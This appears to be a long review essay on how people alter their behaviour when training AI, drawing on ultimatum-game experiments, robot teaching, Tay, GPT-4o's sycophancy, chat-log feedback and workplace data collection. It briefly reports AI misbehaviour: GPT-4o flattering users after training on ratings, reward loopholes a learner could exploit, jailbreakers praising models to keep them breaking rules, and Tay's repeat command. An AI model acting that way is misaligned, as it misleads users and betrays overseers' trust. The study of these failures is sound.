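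In *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), people built chatbots to talk to about their feelings and wanted some say over what the chatbots remembered. Several hoped to avoid returning to negative subjects in later conversations. One suggested a way to block a memory temporarily, because a conversation too painful to revisit now might be useful in a few months. Like a listener protecting a feed, these people were concerned about how the system would behave later, but they asked for a setting that would let them speak freely now and decide afterwards what the chatbot should keep. Without one, they would have to choose between talking about a bad day and keeping it out of later conversations.

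Researchers most often report privacy as the reason chatbot users hold back. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 82 per cent of survey respondents considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and that respondents were unwilling to have them used to improve their experience elsewhere online. Users quoted in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) worried that human reviewers would read their conversations, or that a model trained on them would reveal personal details to strangers. Some people remove names and other details before sending a message. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues tested a panel that helps users do this by detecting a name or address and offering to delete it, make it vaguer or replace it with a false one. A false name changes what a model could learn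 from the message, but the user's aim is to hide information rather than to teach the model.

This research does not establish how many people correct, praise or rate a chatbot to improve its later answers. To find out what people hold back for the same purpose, researchers could adapt Haupt and colleagues' private-mode question and ask what people would say to a chatbot that remembered nothing and never learned from them. For example, someone might ask for a silly poem that they don't request now because they fear the chatbot would then give them whimsical answers at work.

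## Experiments with people who know they are training an AI

The music-player experiment did not directly measure what its participants gave up. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) measured this in money. Participants played a bargaining game in which the obvious way to teach an AI was to turn down cash.

### A game in which fairness costs money

In the ultimatum game, two players have a sum of money to divide, in this case $10. The proposer suggests a split. If the responder accepts it, each player gets the proposed share, and if not, neither gets anything.

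A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but responders often reject offers of less than about 30 per cent of the total. A prominent explanation is that unfair offers make them angry enough to punish the proposer. An angry responder with no thought for the future would also reject a low offer, so a rejection alone doesn't prove that someone is teaching the AI. Testing for teaching requires comparing people who think an AI is learning from them with people who don't.

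In the first experiment, Treiman and colleagues analysed the choices of 213 people recruited online. Each played 24 rounds as the responder, half with a partner described as an AI and half with one described as another participant. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session within a few weeks. On every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would be used to train AI. The control group of 103 heard nothing about training.

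The stakes were small. Besides their basic pay, participants got 5 per cent of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer could cost them at most 15 cents, and on average less than one cent, because that round would probably not be chosen. Someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers would give up an average of 5 cents of the 17.5 cents they could expect from accepting every offer.

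People who thought they were training the AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p = 0.01), but the two groups accepted fair offers about equally often. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no clear difference. The reminder appeared with both kinds of partner, so participants could see rejecting a person's low offer as a way to train the AI too.

Self-interest could explain this result. The bonus in the follow-up session was 15 per cent instead of 5, so each dollar won there was worth three times as much. If the trained AI made all the offers in that session and the bonus again depended on one random round, a 33-cent rise in the AI's average offer would repay a participant who had given up 5 cents. Kool told TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work, that the first group was giving up a little now to "cash in" later, and called this unsurprising.

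### Teaching an AI that only strangers will meet

Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 339 recruits, to test whether people would still teach the AI if they didn't expect to meet it later. One group again expected to meet the AI they trained. Another was told that other participants would meet it but they never would. A control group was told nothing about training.

Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and the table shows how much lower their acceptance rates were. The last column, calculated from the test results and group sizes, gives each difference as a fraction of a standard deviation, which measures how much individuals in a group vary.

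| Group compared with its control group | Test of the difference | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, would meet the AI | t = 2.62, p = 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2, would meet the AI | t = 4.67, p < 0.001 | 0.62 |
| Experiment 2, only others would meet it | t = 4.99, p < 0.001 | 0.69 |

People teaching on behalf of strangers appeared to give up at least as much as people teaching for themselves. The difference between the groups was close to zero (p = 0.69), but with about 100 people in each, the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

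This time, both training groups also accepted fewer of the offers the researchers classed as fair. Most of that difference came from $4 offers, which leave the proposer with $6. The trainers may have been holding out for a more even split, but people in the first experiment did not do this, so the effect may not be reliable.

The second experiment bears directly on shared models, in which one person's teaching mostly benefits other people. In the earlier example of the shared cat-video feed, self-interested users would all watch the video and let the feed get worse. Some participants in this experiment instead rejected unfair offers for the sake of strangers. They gave up what they were offered, even though the AI they thought they were improving would never make them an offer.

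The participants gave up very little money, however. Treiman and colleagues point out that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and that a larger bonus might end the generosity. The low stakes are less of a drawback for understanding everyday use of AI than they would be in a study of wage bargaining, because skipping one song or writing one extra message to a chatbot is also a small sacrifice. The whole task took about six minutes, so the experiment does not show how long people would keep making such sacrifices over hundreds of occasions.

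Participants who trained an AI for somebody else may also have made it fair because they hoped a stranger would do the same for them. Treiman and colleagues suggest testing this by telling people there will be no later session in which anyone could return the favour.

TRIADS describes another version of the experiment that makes the motive harder to identify. The researchers told participants that nobody in the study would meet the trained AI, so rejecting an unfair offer helped neither the participant nor any other player. The results were again very similar. Perhaps people wanted the AI to be fair as a matter of principle, or imagined that someone outside the study would use it. The mention of training may also have made them think harder about fairness, without any plan to influence what the AI did later.

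According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool raised a similar possibility, that the experiment had simply brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and the researchers did not ask participants about their motives. The picture of the webcam could also have had its own effect, since people who feel watched may behave differently even if nothing is learning from them.

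Whatever their motive, participants lost money during the session, so these experiments are better evidence of a present cost than surveys in which people recall avoiding a video. They are weaker evidence of an overall loss. Treiman and colleagues did not report what happened in the follow-up session of the first experiment, so the trainers' later earnings are unknown. Participants who trained an AI for strangers could not expect to earn anything from it, but they may have hoped to gain from one that someone else had trained, or thought a fairer AI was worth a few cents.

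### When the training stops and the habit doesn't

In the formal models, a strategic user who learns that a system has stopped learning should go straight back to naive behaviour, because their choices no longer affect what the system does later. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which the same researchers tested this with the ultimatum game, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. As before, participants changed their choices to train the AI to be fair, whether or not they could benefit from it themselves.

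The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them their responses would not train an AI this time. Those who had trained one before kept up the changed behaviour. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit.

People who reject low offers in order to train an AI give up money in the hope of improving later offers, for themselves or for others. If they keep rejecting low offers after the training has ended, they lose the same money and improve nothing. If people who manage their feeds form similar habits, they might go on skipping songs they like after a service has stopped counting skips, when skipping no longer affects what it recommends.

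The habit could also make it harder for developers to find out what users really like. A company might switch off learning for a month, tell its users and record what they chose. If the habit persisted, some of those choices would still be attempts to train the system. The finding also lends some support to the idea that habit led people in the music-player experiment to adapt even without a promise of recommendations.

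Habit is only one possible explanation for this behaviour. After several minutes of refusing $2 offers, someone may want to be consistent, or may have decided that $2 is an insult. Some participants may not have believed that the training was over. These explanations lead to different predictions. A habit should weaken with time and disappear sooner if refusing becomes expensive, whereas a person who has changed their mind about what is fair would have no reason to change it back.

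### A lesson that pays nobody

In the experiments described so far, the AI was learning to make offers, so a trainer could lose money now and still hope for better offers later. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the AI's role, so that it would learn to respond to offers. In a follow-up session, either the participants or other people would make offers to it.

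For example, a participant who will later propose splits to the AI might be offered $2 out of $10. If they accept, they get $2 and teach the AI to accept $2, so they may be able to keep $8 next time. If they reject, they get nothing now and teach the AI to reject similar offers from them later. A selfish person should therefore accept, whether or not they consider future rounds.

Across three experiments, participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition when they train AI, instead of working out what would earn them the most. The rejections are evidence against the idea that participants were calculating their own earnings. But someone who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to learn to refuse unfair offers would also have rejected them, so we can't tell from the choices alone whether participants were relying on intuition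 or deliberating.

This complicates the theory's division of users into naive and strategic. Many of these participants seem to have changed their behaviour because they were training an AI, but they did not act as a self-interested strategic user would. A developer who corrected for strategic behaviour by assuming that users maximise their own long-run benefit would misjudge these participants.

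In this game, people taught the AI a lesson that many would approve of. Treiman told WashU that this was encouraging, but that "other people might have different agendas." Someone who wants an AI to share a prejudice could be just as willing to pay to influence it. Even well-meaning users may disagree about what is fair when the question is harder than how to split $10. Treiman and colleagues give the example of allocating kidneys, where age, urgency and time on the waiting list can favor different patients.

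### Without the reminder on every round

Real services usually describe training once, in terms that users agree to and may never read, rather than putting a notice beside every choice. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) came closer to this arrangement by letting some participants choose whether to train the AI and whether to read about how their data would train it for future participants.

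Most people agreed to the training, and most did not read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about any training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, brief and detailed explanations led to similar reading times and changes in behaviour.

The result suggests that the earlier experiments overstate how much people adapt when training is mentioned only in passing. If most users click through a consent form and forget about it, most of the data will come from people behaving more or less as usual. The rest will come from people who read the form and are trying to teach the system something, and the developer may be unable to tell the two kinds of data apart.

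However, participants chose whether to read the notice, and those careful enough to read it may also have cared more about fairness to begin with. To measure the effect of the information itself, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read it and make sure they did. Unlike these participants, users of a real service can also notice their feed changing after they click on something, even if they never read the terms.

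### What the AI was supposed to learn

Different AI systems learn different things from the same rejection, but Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants in the 2023 experiments how the AI would learn from their choices. They recognise that the results depend on what participants assumed.

Suppose the AI learns to maximise its own earnings, and people always accept an even split, which leaves the AI with $5. If people accept a $3 offer 80 per cent of the time, that offer earns the AI an average of 0.8 × $7 = $5.60, so it learns to offer $3. If trainers lower the acceptance rate to 65 per cent, the average falls to $4.55 and the AI learns to split the money evenly. The better offer for the AI changes at an acceptance rate of about 71 per cent, so a fairly small change in how people respond can have a large effect on what it offers.

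Treiman and colleagues also mention the possibility of an AI designed to leave the responder with as little as possible. Because a rejected offer leaves the responder with nothing, each rejection would train this AI to keep making offers that people refuse. The participants gave up money to train the AI, but they had no way of knowing whether it was the first kind, on which rejections would have had the intended effect, or this one, on which they would have had the opposite effect.

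People tend to fill in such gaps with guesses about what an AI is like. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) studied people being assessed for selection, for example as job candidates. These people presented themselves as more analytical when they thought an AI was assessing them, because they believed that AI particularly values analytical qualities. They were trying to be chosen, not to train an AI, but they too acted on their beliefs about it. Treiman and colleagues expect that people would become more punitive if they were told that the AI was trying to maximise its own earnings.

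All of these experiments by Treiman and colleagues used the ultimatum game. A lesson in fairness is easy to recognise in this game, because the responder can only accept or reject an offer, and rejecting it punishes the proposer. The researchers suggest trying other bargaining games. Studies of people teaching robots cover some of what the ultimatum game leaves out, because participants can watch the learner change and give it more feedback than a yes or a no.

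### Praise as a message

A standard reinforcement-learning system treats reward as a score. In *Teachable robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) tested whether people also use reward as a score when they give it. They asked people with no special training to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by giving it positive and negative rewards.

Some of their participants also rewarded an object that the robot had not yet touched, as a hint about what to do next. Participants gave more positive than negative feedback, possibly to keep the robot motivated, and changed how they taught as they formed an idea of how it learned. When Thomaz and Breazeal changed the robot to suit this behaviour, partly by giving people a separate way to direct its attention, it learned better on several measures.

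Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) compared the two uses of reward directly in *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. If people treat reward as a score, they should give it so that the learner earns the most by doing the whole task correctly. If they treat it as a message, they should praise each correct action and criticise each wrong one, without tracking the total. The researchers found that people strongly tended to treat reward as a message.

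An invented example shows how a learner that adds up praise can go wrong. Someone is teaching a robot to carry a cup to the kitchen, three steps away. They give it +1 for each step towards the kitchen and, being kind, only −0.5 for a step back. Going straight there earns the robot 3 points. But each time it steps back and then forward again, it gains another half a point:

−0.5 + 1 = +0.5

If the robot does this ten times on the way, it ends up with 8 points. A robot that maximises its score therefore learns to delay for as long as the person keeps responding. The person meant the feedback as directions, "yes, that way" and "no, not that way", and a robot that interpreted it as directions would go straight to the kitchen.

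Stricter criticism would fix the problem in this case, because the detour earns nothing if a step back scores −1. But people who lean towards praise, as Thomaz and Breazeal's participants did, are likely to leave such loopholes open without noticing. This loophole comes from the teacher's politeness, unlike the one Cursor's Composer found in a reward that its developers had designed.

### Feedback that changes with the learner

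People also judge a learner by its recent performance. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had people train a virtual dog whose behaviour got better, got worse or stayed the same. People then gave different feedback on identical behaviour, depending on what the dog had done before. A trainer may praise an action by a poor learner but find the same action disappointing from a good one.

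This violates the exogeneity assumption in a new way. A listener who skips a guilty pleasure is reacting to how the algorithm will use the skip, whereas the dog's trainers were reacting to how the dog already behaved. In both cases, the developer cannot treat the feedback as a fixed judgment of the action.

The mistake matters most when people stop praising correct actions. Suppose a person gives a robot +1 for putting a plate in the right cupboard during the first week, but by the third week says nothing because the robot always gets it right. If the robot scores actions by recent feedback, the correct cupboard's score has dropped from 1 to 0. A different cupboard that once earned +0.3 for a good try now scores higher, and the robot may start using it just when the person thought they had finished teaching it.

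MacGlashan and colleagues designed a learning method for this kind of feedback. It treats praise as a sign that an action was better than the learner's usual behaviour, and criticism as a sign that it was worse. Silence after a correct action then means that the action was as expected, so it does not prompt the learner to change its behaviour. They used the method to teach a physical robot several behaviours.

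Chatbots and coding assistants could face a similar problem if their users stop pressing the thumbs-up button once good answers become normal. If the number of thumbs-ups then fell, the count alone would not show whether the product had improved and people had come to expect more of it, or whether they had stopped bothering to use the button.

### Different teachers, different lessons

A shared model has to learn from many people, who may teach in different ways. In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) observed 40 people teaching a mobile robot that had an arm, over a total of 200 sessions. Like a system that learns from use, the robot kept learning from one session to the next.

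Teaching styles varied considerably between people, and experts taught differently from novices. Ayub and colleagues argue that robots should adapt to the individual teacher, and that the tightly controlled tests common in continual learning research leave out much of what real users do. In their study, however, a teacher's style did not affect how well the robot performed.

That is reassuring for robots whose users show them an object and name it, because "this is a mug" means much the same whoever says it. The meaning of praise and silence depends more on the person. If one person praises every attempt and another speaks up only when something goes wrong, a model that adds their rewards together will give the first person far more influence over what it learns, even if both want the same thing.

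## Records of deployed systems: what user feedback taught them

In the experiments on human teachers, researchers knew what they had told each participant about the AI. A company reviewing the records of a real product knows only what users did and how the product changed. If the product got worse, users may have taught it badly on purpose, their feedback may have been noisy, or the company may have rewarded the wrong thing.

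### Tay: how much it learned and how much it repeated

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated the slang of a teenage American girl, on Twitter and two messaging services. The company called it an experiment in "conversational understanding", according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Within hours Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

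Many commentators concluded that Tay had learned bigotry from the people who talked to it. Microsoft's first statement, which Ingram (2016) quoted in *Fortune*, also suggested this: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate."

A simpler explanation for many of the worst messages is that Tay would repeat whatever a user typed after the words "repeat after me". A guest in an interview broadcast by the radio station WCLK (2016) described this as a game that Microsoft had programmed. People who had failed to get bigoted answers out of Tay used the game to make it repeat bigoted statements.

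The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced how this spread. A thread about Tay opened on the message board 4chan at 11:00, and its members provoked the bot for almost six hours without changing it much. At about 16:50 someone found the command by accident, and five minutes later another user posted instructions. People then shared pictures of Tay's replies, often without the prompts that had produced them.

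If Tay had learned these phrases, they should have turned up later in conversations with people who hadn't asked for them. The blogger at first wrote that this had happened, then searched for examples, found none and withdrew the claim. The search covered only public messages, and the blogger had no access to Tay's code.

Tay also posted some offensive messages without the command. A press report from the time, kept in the AI Incident Database, describes Tay calling feminism a "cult" and declaring "i love feminism now". It gave one admiring reply and one insulting reply to mentions of Caitlyn Jenner, and nobody had asked it to repeat either. One would expect such contradictions from a program that combines text from many sources, possibly including recent users. MIT Technology Review's *How to fix Microsoft's offensive chatbot using tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) confirms that Tay was designed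 to reuse text from its conversations, but questions whether "recording, slicing, and reassembling" strings of words counts as learning.

A deliberate campaign targeted Tay, but it worked mainly through a command that required no learning. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability. This explanation fits the evidence better than the company's first statement did.

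A bot less famous than Tay is a better example of bad teaching. Exploring Possibility Space quotes a developer whose chatbot became "casually racist" a day or two after it was switched on. The developer read the logs and traced the change to one hostile user. After several months of talking to other people, the bot was much less racist, though it still lapsed occasionally. This is one person's anecdote, but the developer could match the bot's output to what somebody had taught it, which nobody has done publicly for Tay.

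### GPT-4o: rewarding answers that please

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had enough evidence of the problem to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

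In its short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. According to that account, the company trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, covering such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

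An invented example shows how a mixture can tip. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.7. If ratings have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

frank answer = 0.8 − 0.3w
flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.1w

The frank answer earns more reward as long as w is below one half. Two changes that each moved 30 per cent of the weight to signals like this one would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make flattery earn more. This resembles OpenAI's account, in which each change had looked beneficial by itself.

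How much the ratings contributed is uncertain. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment and does not compare versions trained with and without the ratings. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

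The company had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and chose to rely on the evaluations and the A/B test, a decision it now calls wrong.

Part of the problem was that the A/B test used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its measures. The model had just been trained on the same kind of ratings, so if it had learned to please people, it would score well whether or not it helped them. Cursor's count of edits that survive in the code is harder to inflate.

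Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users were trying to teach the model to flatter them. Someone who presses thumbs-up because an answer pleased them is behaving naively, and the rating may accurately reflect how they felt. The company's mistake was to give these momentary reactions too much influence over the model's behaviour. A system that learns from its users can therefore become worse for them even if none of them acts strategically. Because GPT-4o was a shared model, people who had never rated an answer also got the flattery.

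### Complaints and praise in chat logs

A written complaint ought to teach a model more than a thumbs-down, because it often explains what was wrong with the answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested this on conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which came from a website where people compare anonymous models.

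The researchers first went through 109 conversations by hand. In the later turns, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback on the previous answer, and hardly any of it was praise. Refusals were not the main cause of complaint, since they made up less than 3 per cent of answers and were about as common among answers that drew complaints as among the rest.

Training requires far more conversations than anyone can label by hand, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, find the feedback. When they checked its results against their own labels, only 61 per cent of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it had found only 36 per cent of the messages that did. A developer who relies on a similar classifier will misread many users before training begins.

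Liu and colleagues then collected 20,000 exchanges in which a user had complained, and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to each request. In one condition the model saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the first answer and the complaint. They trained two small open models on the results and tested them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, each with a follow-up, and WildBench, which has longer and more complicated requests from real users. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat.

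| Model and test | Before training | Trained on answers written without the complaint | Trained on answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised scores on the short questions but lowered them on the long ones. With the LMSYS conversations, the complaints raised Vicuna's score slightly on the short questions, made no difference to Mistral's, and again lowered both models' scores on the long ones. Mistral's large improvement came mostly from copying a stronger model. On WildBench, randomly chosen conversations worked at least as well for this copying as conversations in which someone had complained.

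Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildBench requests state explicitly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow such instructions less closely. Suppose someone asks for a summary and then complains that it isn't in bullet points. Training on the corrected answer teaches the model to produce bullet points for a request that never mentioned them, but the next person who asks for a summary may want a paragraph.

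Another of their results supports this explanation. They used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new answer for the LMSYS conversations. The model rated the answer written with the complaint higher 48 per cent of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19 per cent of the time when it was given only the original request. Much of what the complaint added was useful only to the person who had complained. Jin and colleagues did get a modest benefit from users' comments after heavy filtering.

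Praise was an even less reliable guide. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because people tended to praise a model for going along with requests it should have refused. Many of the LMSYS users who gave praise were trying to get the model to break its safety rules (a jailbreak), and they praised it to keep it going. When Liu and colleagues trained Vicuna to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely, its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with the WildChat data and to 21.3 with the LMSYS data.

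These users were deliberately trying to change the model's next reply, not to influence a model that a developer might later train on the log. Many LMSYS users also came to the site to test models rather than to get something done, so even their sincere reactions may be a poor guide to what people want from an assistant at work.

### When politeness passes for success

Misreading users does more damage when a model trains on its own mistakes every night. Kongsilp (2026) studied this in *Learning through Discernment*, using models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The users were simulated, so the results describe how such a system learns but aren't evidence of how polite real people are.

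In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights attempted 30 shopping tasks a day in a mock online shop. At night, a judge chose which attempts the model would learn from, and training adjusted a small set of extra weights attached to it. The model initially scored about 13 out of 100 on a regular exam of other tasks, mainly because it usually ran out of steps before buying anything.

When the judge had access to the true outcome of each attempt, the score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the average score reached 55 on day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Kongsilp also ran a year-long version in which the model judged its own work and had access to the users' comments. Its score peaked at 52 in the first week and ended the year at 5.

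When a model grades itself, its standards can drift along with its behavior, so Kongsilp used a separate, frozen model as the judge. The judge was given the user's request and reaction, but not what the shopping model had done. In one version, the simulated shoppers behaved more like people. Some complained, some gave vague replies, and some thanked the assistant for a failed attempt. In two of the five runs, the shopping model did nearly as well as when trained on the true outcome. In the other three, its score fell to between 0 and 3 after one night and never recovered.

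The judge scored between one and three polite goodbyes as successes. In one case, a shopper asked for a pair of loafers, the model bought nothing, and the shopper left saying "thank you so much for trying to help me!" The judge gave the conversation the top score. Training then made the model more likely to finish without buying anything, which produced more failures and more polite goodbyes to train on.

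Mistakes on the first night matter so much partly because a new model fails most of the time. Suppose a judge accepts half of all successes and one in ten failures for training. If 4 of the day's 30 attempts succeed, it accepts an average of 2 successes and 2.6 failures. When 24 succeed, it accepts an average of 12 successes and 0.6 failures. In Kongsilp's experiments, seven of the 20 shopping runs with a judge of this kind learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below.

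Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and ignores it if not. On recorded reactions, this judge mistook 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8 per cent for the earlier one. The comparison somewhat favours the new judge, because its labelling guide included an example almost identical to the loafers case. The new judge also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59 per cent compared with 70 per cent for the earlier one.

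Four of the five runs with the new judge scored between 53 and 60 on day 14. By day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, although few of their lessons were wrong. They were getting about two lessons a day, compared with 20 under the judge that knew the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't know whether the shortage caused the decline, since earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer lessons.

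Interpreting feedback more accurately can't help when users don't know what happened. In a customer-service test, simulated customers talked to an agent but could not see the database that held their bookings and orders. They sincerely thanked it for changes it hadn't made, and 80 per cent of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. Over a month, the larger of the two models tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 23 per cent of its exam tasks to completing 4 per cent.

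The same model also fell to 13 per cent when it learned from true outcomes, so misplaced thanks were not the only cause. About three quarters of that training concerned airline bookings, and the model got worse at other work. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 per cent could be chance. The result is clearer on the airline tasks, which both versions practised. The version trained on true outcomes scored 35 per cent, and the one trained on customers' reactions scored 2 per cent.

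In the shop, a user who acts strategically to teach the assistant would do better than a polite one. The assistant learns from each shopper individually, so a shopper who says "you didn't find any shoes" is a little less polite but gets a more useful assistant the next day. The airline customers can't do this because they don't know there is anything to correct.

### Workers whose employers train AI on their work

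Some people have a reason to teach a system badly or not at all, because it may take over their jobs. In April 2026, Meta began recording its US employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional screenshots, to train AI agents. Meta told staff in a memo that they could improve its models "simply by doing their daily work", as quoted in Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026). Employees could not opt out, and several called the tracking "dystopian" in internal messages, according to an analysis published by RTÉ.

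Gans and Landry (2026) report in *Training Your Replacement* that many Meta employees believed the data would train systems to replace them. Meta was cutting about a tenth of its workforce at the time. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition to cancel the programme or make it optional, and by June Meta had scaled it back. This open protest doesn't show that anyone moved the mouse differently to mislead the model.

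Reports from China describe something closer to deliberate bad teaching. Employees there can use a tool called "anti-distillation.skill" to rewrite the knowledge documents they hand over, replacing the real insights with "correct but useless nonsense" and keeping the originals for themselves. Caixin Global's *When employees leave their AI clones carry on working* (2026) reports that it drew more than 4 million views, which indicates interest but doesn't measure how many employees gave their employer a rewritten document. Another tool, "keep-a-hand.skill", helps workers identify the skills that are hardest to replace, such as critical judgment, so that they can withhold them and hand over only routine procedures.

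Gans and Landry cite a recent survey in which 91 per cent of full-time US workers named at least one thing they could do to limit the data their employer records. The most common choices were to communicate off the record and to write less detailed documentation. This evidence has a similar gap, because workers were asked what they could do, and many may never do it.

Gans and Landry point out that a worker can produce as much as before while leaving the system little to learn from, for instance by not labelling unusual cases or by dealing with customers through unrecorded channels, so an employer might not notice. In their economic model, a firm that pays only wages may have to train its AI more slowly than it could, because workers obstruct the training if it would finish before the firm was likely to catch them. A large enough bonus on completion removes the problem, if workers trust the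 firm to pay it. Because these workers lose their jobs once the system has learned from them, withholding good lessons may be the strategic choice.

### Why logs can't reveal the motive

An employer's records contain what a worker wrote, but not what the worker left out or why. Records of music and video use have the same limitation. Suppose a listener plays 60 per cent of the ballads a service offers in May and 40 per cent in June. They may have grown tired of some of them. Or they may like as many as before but skip a third of those they like, so that the service will offer more of something else:

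0.60 × ⅔ = 0.40

The log looks the same whether the listener's taste has changed or the listener has been skipping songs to teach the algorithm. More data wouldn't help if the listener kept behaving the same way, because the log records the song and the response but not what the listener believes about the algorithm. Something else has to change to tell the two explanations apart. For example, if the service stopped learning from skips and the listener knew it, someone whose taste had changed would still play 40 per cent, while someone who had been teaching the algorithm should go back to 60.

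A company could test this by randomly assigning users to four groups. The system would keep learning from two of the groups and stop learning from the other two, and the company would tell only one group in each pair whether the system is learning from them. If the company just switched off learning for one group and told them all, it couldn't separate their response to the news from their response to the different songs in their feeds. Even with four groups, differences in users' behaviour would gradually produce different feeds. The company could still compare reactions fairly by mixing the same randomly chosen songs into everyone's feed.

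To keep privacy concerns from affecting the result, the notice should say that the service still keeps the record but will not use it to choose songs. The company would need to check which users had read and believed the notice, and run the test long enough for users to lose any habit of teaching the system. If users share a model, the company would have to assign whole firms or regions rather than individuals and give each firm or region its own copy, because otherwise what one group teaches the model would change what the other group receives.

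To find out whether teaching the algorithm leaves users worse off, the company would need a measure other than clicks and ratings. It could ask people how much they enjoyed what they heard, and promise not to feed their answers to the algorithm. It would have to keep asking for months, because a week-long test would count the songs people gave up but miss most of the better recommendations they had hoped to get in return.

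## Ways to separate use from teaching, and the evidence for them

A listener who skips a song they like does so because skipping both stops the music and teaches the service. Designers can weaken the connection between use and teaching by letting people use a system without teaching it, by giving them another way to teach it, or by changing what the system infers from their behaviour. Some of these remedies are ordinary settings in the main chatbots, while others have been studied only in proofs or small experiments.

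### Use that leaves no lesson

In the cat-video example, the user did best when they could watch the video while the app treated it as skipped. ChatGPT's temporary chats come close to this. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, they stay out of the user's history, create no memories and do not train models, though OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety reasons. Before starting one, the user can choose whether it may use existing memories. Someone could therefore ask for a silly poem that suits their taste without making later answers sillier. However, ChatGPT also won't remember anything from the chat that would have been useful later.

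ChatGPT has separate settings for memory, which adapts its answers to one user, and for training, which changes the model everyone shares. Turning off training keeps new conversations out of future models, but ChatGPT can still remember the user. Someone worried about getting whimsical answers at work needs the memory setting, because turning off training wouldn't prevent them.

The table compares these rules for personal accounts with those in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*. The storage periods for Claude come from Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025).

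| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| When chats can train models | Unless the user turns off "Improve the model for everyone" | While "Keep activity" is on | If the user allows it |
| What else changes if the user refuses | Nothing in the chat history | New chats leave the activity record, and some connected apps stop working | Anthropic keeps chats for 30 days instead of five years |
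| What the company may still use if the user then sends feedback | The whole conversation | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats | Whatever the user submits with it |

Users who refuse training lose the most with Gemini, which can no longer look things up in Google Workspace or carry out tasks in a remote browser once they turn off "Keep activity". Still, Google's users have a clearer choice than they did when *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found no clear way to opt out at Google or Meta.

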